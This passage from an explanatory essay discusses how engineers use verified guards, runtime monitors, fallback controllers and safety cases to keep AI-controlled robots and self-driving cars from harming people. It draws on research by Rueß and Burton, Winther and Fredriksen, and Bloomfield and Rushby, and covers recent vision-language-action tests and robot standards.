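A state can belong to *S* even if the driver has lost control, as long as the braking system can still prevent a crash. For the household robot on a dry floor, *S* contains every combination of speed and distance from which the brakes would stop it in time. The robot's maker can write this set down because it depends on only a few numbers.

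Rueß and Burton doubt that anyone can write *S* down for a machine in open surroundings, meaning ones too varied for anyone to specify the right action in every case. They divide states into those known to be safe, those known to be unsafe, and those nobody has yet identified as either. Engineers can try to enlarge the set of known safe states and discover more of the unsafe ones, but they can't tell when they have found them all.

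The set of safe states can also change after they have written it down. Suppose the family buys a rug that slides when the robot brakes on it. Some states that used to be safe no longer are, but the proof is still based on the old set. A machine also can't always determine which state it is in. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers, which can produce false radar echoes.

They suggest that a machine should estimate its own uncertainty while it runs and act more cautiously when it is high. For example, a monitor can compare a camera image with the images the network was trained on, and switch to a safer source of information if the image is unfamiliar. But a network can misread a familiar image. Rueß and Burton point out that measuring distance from the training images gives an uncertainty of zero even for a training image that the network gets wrong.

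They accept that a verified guard can take the AI out of the safety-critical path, but they think this works only for a fairly small class of automated systems, and not for machines that act autonomously and keep learning.

### Whether the AI itself has to be safe

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, are more optimistic. They argue that people can use AI safely without showing that the AI itself is safe. If conventional equipment prevents accidents, a mistake by the AI may stop a train or shut down a chemical plant, but it shouldn't hurt anyone. The AI's mistakes are then mainly a problem of reliability, for which the standard of proof is usually much lower. They think the AI could even keep learning in service, because the protection provided by the conventional equipment doesn't depend on how the AI works.

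If a plant already has a separate, verified shutdown system, engineers can add an AI controller and keep the old one as a fallback. They also add a monitor that switches to the old controller when the AI performs badly. The shutdown system still provides the safety, so the engineers only have to show that the new parts can't interfere with it.

If the plant has no separate shutdown system, the monitor and the old controller have to provide the safety. The engineers must then show that:

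1. the monitor detects trouble and switches to the old controller before the plant becomes unsafe;
2. the old controller can keep the plant safe from that point;
3. neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that this depends on how fast the plant can change. If a tank is 30 centimetres from overflowing and the water rises by 1 centimetre a minute, a monitor has half an hour to act. If a robot's arm is moving a knife at half a metre per second towards a hand 10 centimetres away, it has 0.2 seconds. For fast machines, a monitor may have to check each command before the machine carries it out. But such a monitor will also reject good movements that its designers didn't think of.

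The two cases are upgrades of systems that people already know how to control safely. A robot that clears a family's table has no such predecessor, so somebody first has to build a fallback that is safe around children and knives, which is a large part of the original problem.

### Guards that also have to recognise people

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that engineers should put as little trust in AI as they can, but they object that a guard needs information about its surroundings. Some guards can get this information without AI. For example, a conventional navigation system can tell whether an unmanned aircraft is inside its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back. Many robots can work in a similar "virtual cage".

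A guard for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians, and so far only machine learning can interpret a busy street well enough to provide them. If the guard uses the same picture of the street as the driving software, and this picture leaves out a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that runs her over, even if the guard's own calculations are verified and correct.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking across a road in Arizona with a bicycle, an accident that illustrates the difficulty. The car's radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. During the next 4.4 seconds its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, classified her as "other", as a vehicle, as a bicycle, as unknown and then as a bicycle again. As a result, the software never established where she was going, although its sensors had detected her.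 Bloomfield and Rushby note that Uber combined the sensors particularly badly and that better methods now exist, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for these either.

Winther and Fredriksen suggest avoiding AI in a car's safety functions. Radar or lidar with simple rules could prevent collisions, and a cable under the road could keep the car in its lane, though only on roads that have one. Simple collision avoidance is more practical, and the United States will require automatic emergency braking on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. But the American Automobile Association tested existing systems and found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. Sudden braking can also cause accidents.

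Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers of protection. Nuclear plants have an ordinary control system, a second system that keeps the plant within limits, and a verified system that shuts it down. In a car, the layers could be the driving software, a separate AI system used only for safety, and simple emergency braking. Suppose the driving software classifies an object on the road as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would detect only an obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. The safety system could have changed lanes earlier, just in case. Nobody has to prove that this middle layer always works, because its main purpose is to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

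They also suggest giving a car several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a guard for fast roads would look farther ahead and control the car's speed. Another part would have to identify the conditions and choose the guard, and engineers would have to verify that part too.

A household robot's last layer of protection might be a bumper that cuts the motor on contact. This is adequate for a soft, slow robot, but it acts too late if the arm is holding a carving knife. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough, for instance by giving a driverless bus its own track. The robot's maker could likewise have it carry knives only in a closed box, so that a latch largely replaces a guard that would have to recognise hands.

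### When stopping is dangerous

Guards are easiest to build when a machine can make itself safe by stopping. A railway signal can turn red when its equipment fails, and the trains wait. Sha and his colleagues included a safety controller in their 1995 design for machines that don't fail safely. A Boeing 777, for example, has to keep flying, so its fallback is a complete flight controller.

Stopping may also only move the danger elsewhere. A Waymo car that stopped on a freeway caused a crash between two other vehicles, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that San Francisco has recorded dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. Even a nuclear plant isn't always safe as soon as it shuts down, because operators may still have to act, as they did at Fukushima.

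A household robot can't safely freeze while its gripper is closed on a child's hand or it is helping a grandmother out of a chair. A robot that balances on two legs falls over if a guard cuts its power, perhaps onto a child. Its fallback has to keep it upright or lower it gently, which requires working sensors, motors and fairly complicated software. The more the fallback has to do, the harder it is to verify, and the less the manufacturer gains by verifying it instead of the main controller.

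### Experiments on vision-language-action models

Researchers are now testing safeguards for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a monitor may take so long to diagnose a problem that it causes the collision it was meant to prevent. One monitor it describes learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the objects around it normally move. It can signal something unusual within 100 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels up to 10 centimetres. The robot can then back up or plan again. The monitor detects only departures from the demonstrations, so it may miss a danger that was present in them.

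*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests guards that people can instruct in ordinary language. The researchers trained some guards to enforce a single rule and another to enforce whichever rule it received, then tried each on the same 50 scenes per task. Both kinds reduced collisions compared with an unguarded robot. However, when the guards had to work from images instead of exact obstacle positions, collision rates remained high in two tasks, grabbing and wiping. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's objection, because the guards had the most trouble when they had to find the obstacles themselves. The tests were also small. Even zero collisions in 50 scenes would support only a collision rate below about 6%.

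*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes another guard, which reads part of the guarded model's "attention", the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the rest of the calculation. The researchers tested it with a model called π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with added obstacles. In one test an obstacle crosses the scene in 1.5 seconds. The robot receives 20 commands a second, so the guard has 30 chances to respond, and it must update the obstacle's position each time.

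Their main measure is the share of attempts in which the robot finishes its task without touching an obstacle. A robot that finishes 80 of 100 tasks but touches an obstacle in ten of those 80 scores 70%. A robot that never moves scores zero, which makes this a better measure than collisions alone, which would favour that robot.

Reading the model's attention saves time because the model has already calculated it. But the guard then depends on the same perception as the model, so both may fail at the same moment. A guard with its own sensor would be slower and more expensive, but more likely to detect a child the model missed.

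The collision tests also leave out most of the harm a household robot can do. A guard that only keeps the arm away from obstacles would let it put a lit candle under a curtain. A robot constitution can forbid this in words, but another language model has to apply the rule, and nobody has verified that model either.

### Making a safety case

A manufacturer that relies on a guard has to show that the guard, the robot and the home are safe together, which it can do with a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a safety case contains claims about the system or its surroundings, evidence such as tests and measurements, and an argument that connects them. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on still smaller ones or directly on evidence.

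Suppose the manufacturer's main claim is that its robot will hardly ever drive into a person in homes with level floors. The case might include these smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| If the sensor reports a person in time, the robot stops before reaching her | Proof of stopping distance, brake tests on wet tiles | A sliding rug |
| The sensor reports everyone in time | Trials with adults and children, standing and on the floor | A child hidden behind a chair |
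| The neural network can't disable or delay the guard | A separate processor, timing tests | A shared power supply |
| Stopping doesn't create another danger | Study of each task the robot performs | Someone leaning on the robot |

Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to search for such refutations before the system goes into use. The table shows that even an excellent proof about the brakes does not support the claim about the sensor. If the sensor relies on a neural network, that claim will probably be the weakest part of the case.

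A good safety case can also let engineers predict a longer period without failures from the same amount of testing. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if an otherwise unknown system runs for *n* hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for another *n*. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if engineers are already 95% confident that the system contains no faults, the same test makes about 10*n* further hours without a failure likely. A guard that passed 10,000 hours of tests could then go into service for 100,000 hours, and experience from its first year could justify using it on more robots in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think engineers can currently justify such confidence in a neural network, but it may be possible for a simple guard.

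Philip Koopman, who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars and wrote the 2025 book Embodied AI Safety, has criticised this way of building up confidence because the first users bear more risk than later ones. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it if engineers have good reasons for their initial confidence. They concede his point about early users but consider the method ethical if even the initial risk is tolerable.

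Koopman and a colleague also proposed measuring whether the smaller claims in a safety case are true while the system is in use. Suppose a car should keep at least 1 metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong. Either problem can be noticed before anybody is hurt. Similarly, a robot's manufacturer could count how often the fallback takes over, and investigate if it happened 50 times a day instead of the five predicted in the safety case.

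### Robot standards and law

Factories have long protected workers from robot arms with fences, light beams that stop the arm when somebody crosses them, and limits on speed and force. These methods work the same way whether an engineer wrote the arm's movements or a neural network chose them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of its main standards for industrial robots in 2025. ISO 10218-1 covers the robot itself and ISO 10218-2 covers the installation in which it works, but neither was written for robots in homes.

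ISO has also been preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. The standard is needed because the usual fallback, an emergency stop that cuts the power, makes these robots fall over.

The European Union adopted a new Machinery Regulation in 2023, and most of it applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This covers a guard that keeps learning in the home, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose weights the manufacturer froze before selling the robot. Because the requirement applies only to safety components, a manufacturer can avoid this assessment by using a neural network to clear the table and conventional equipment to protect people nearby, if it can find equipment that is good enough.
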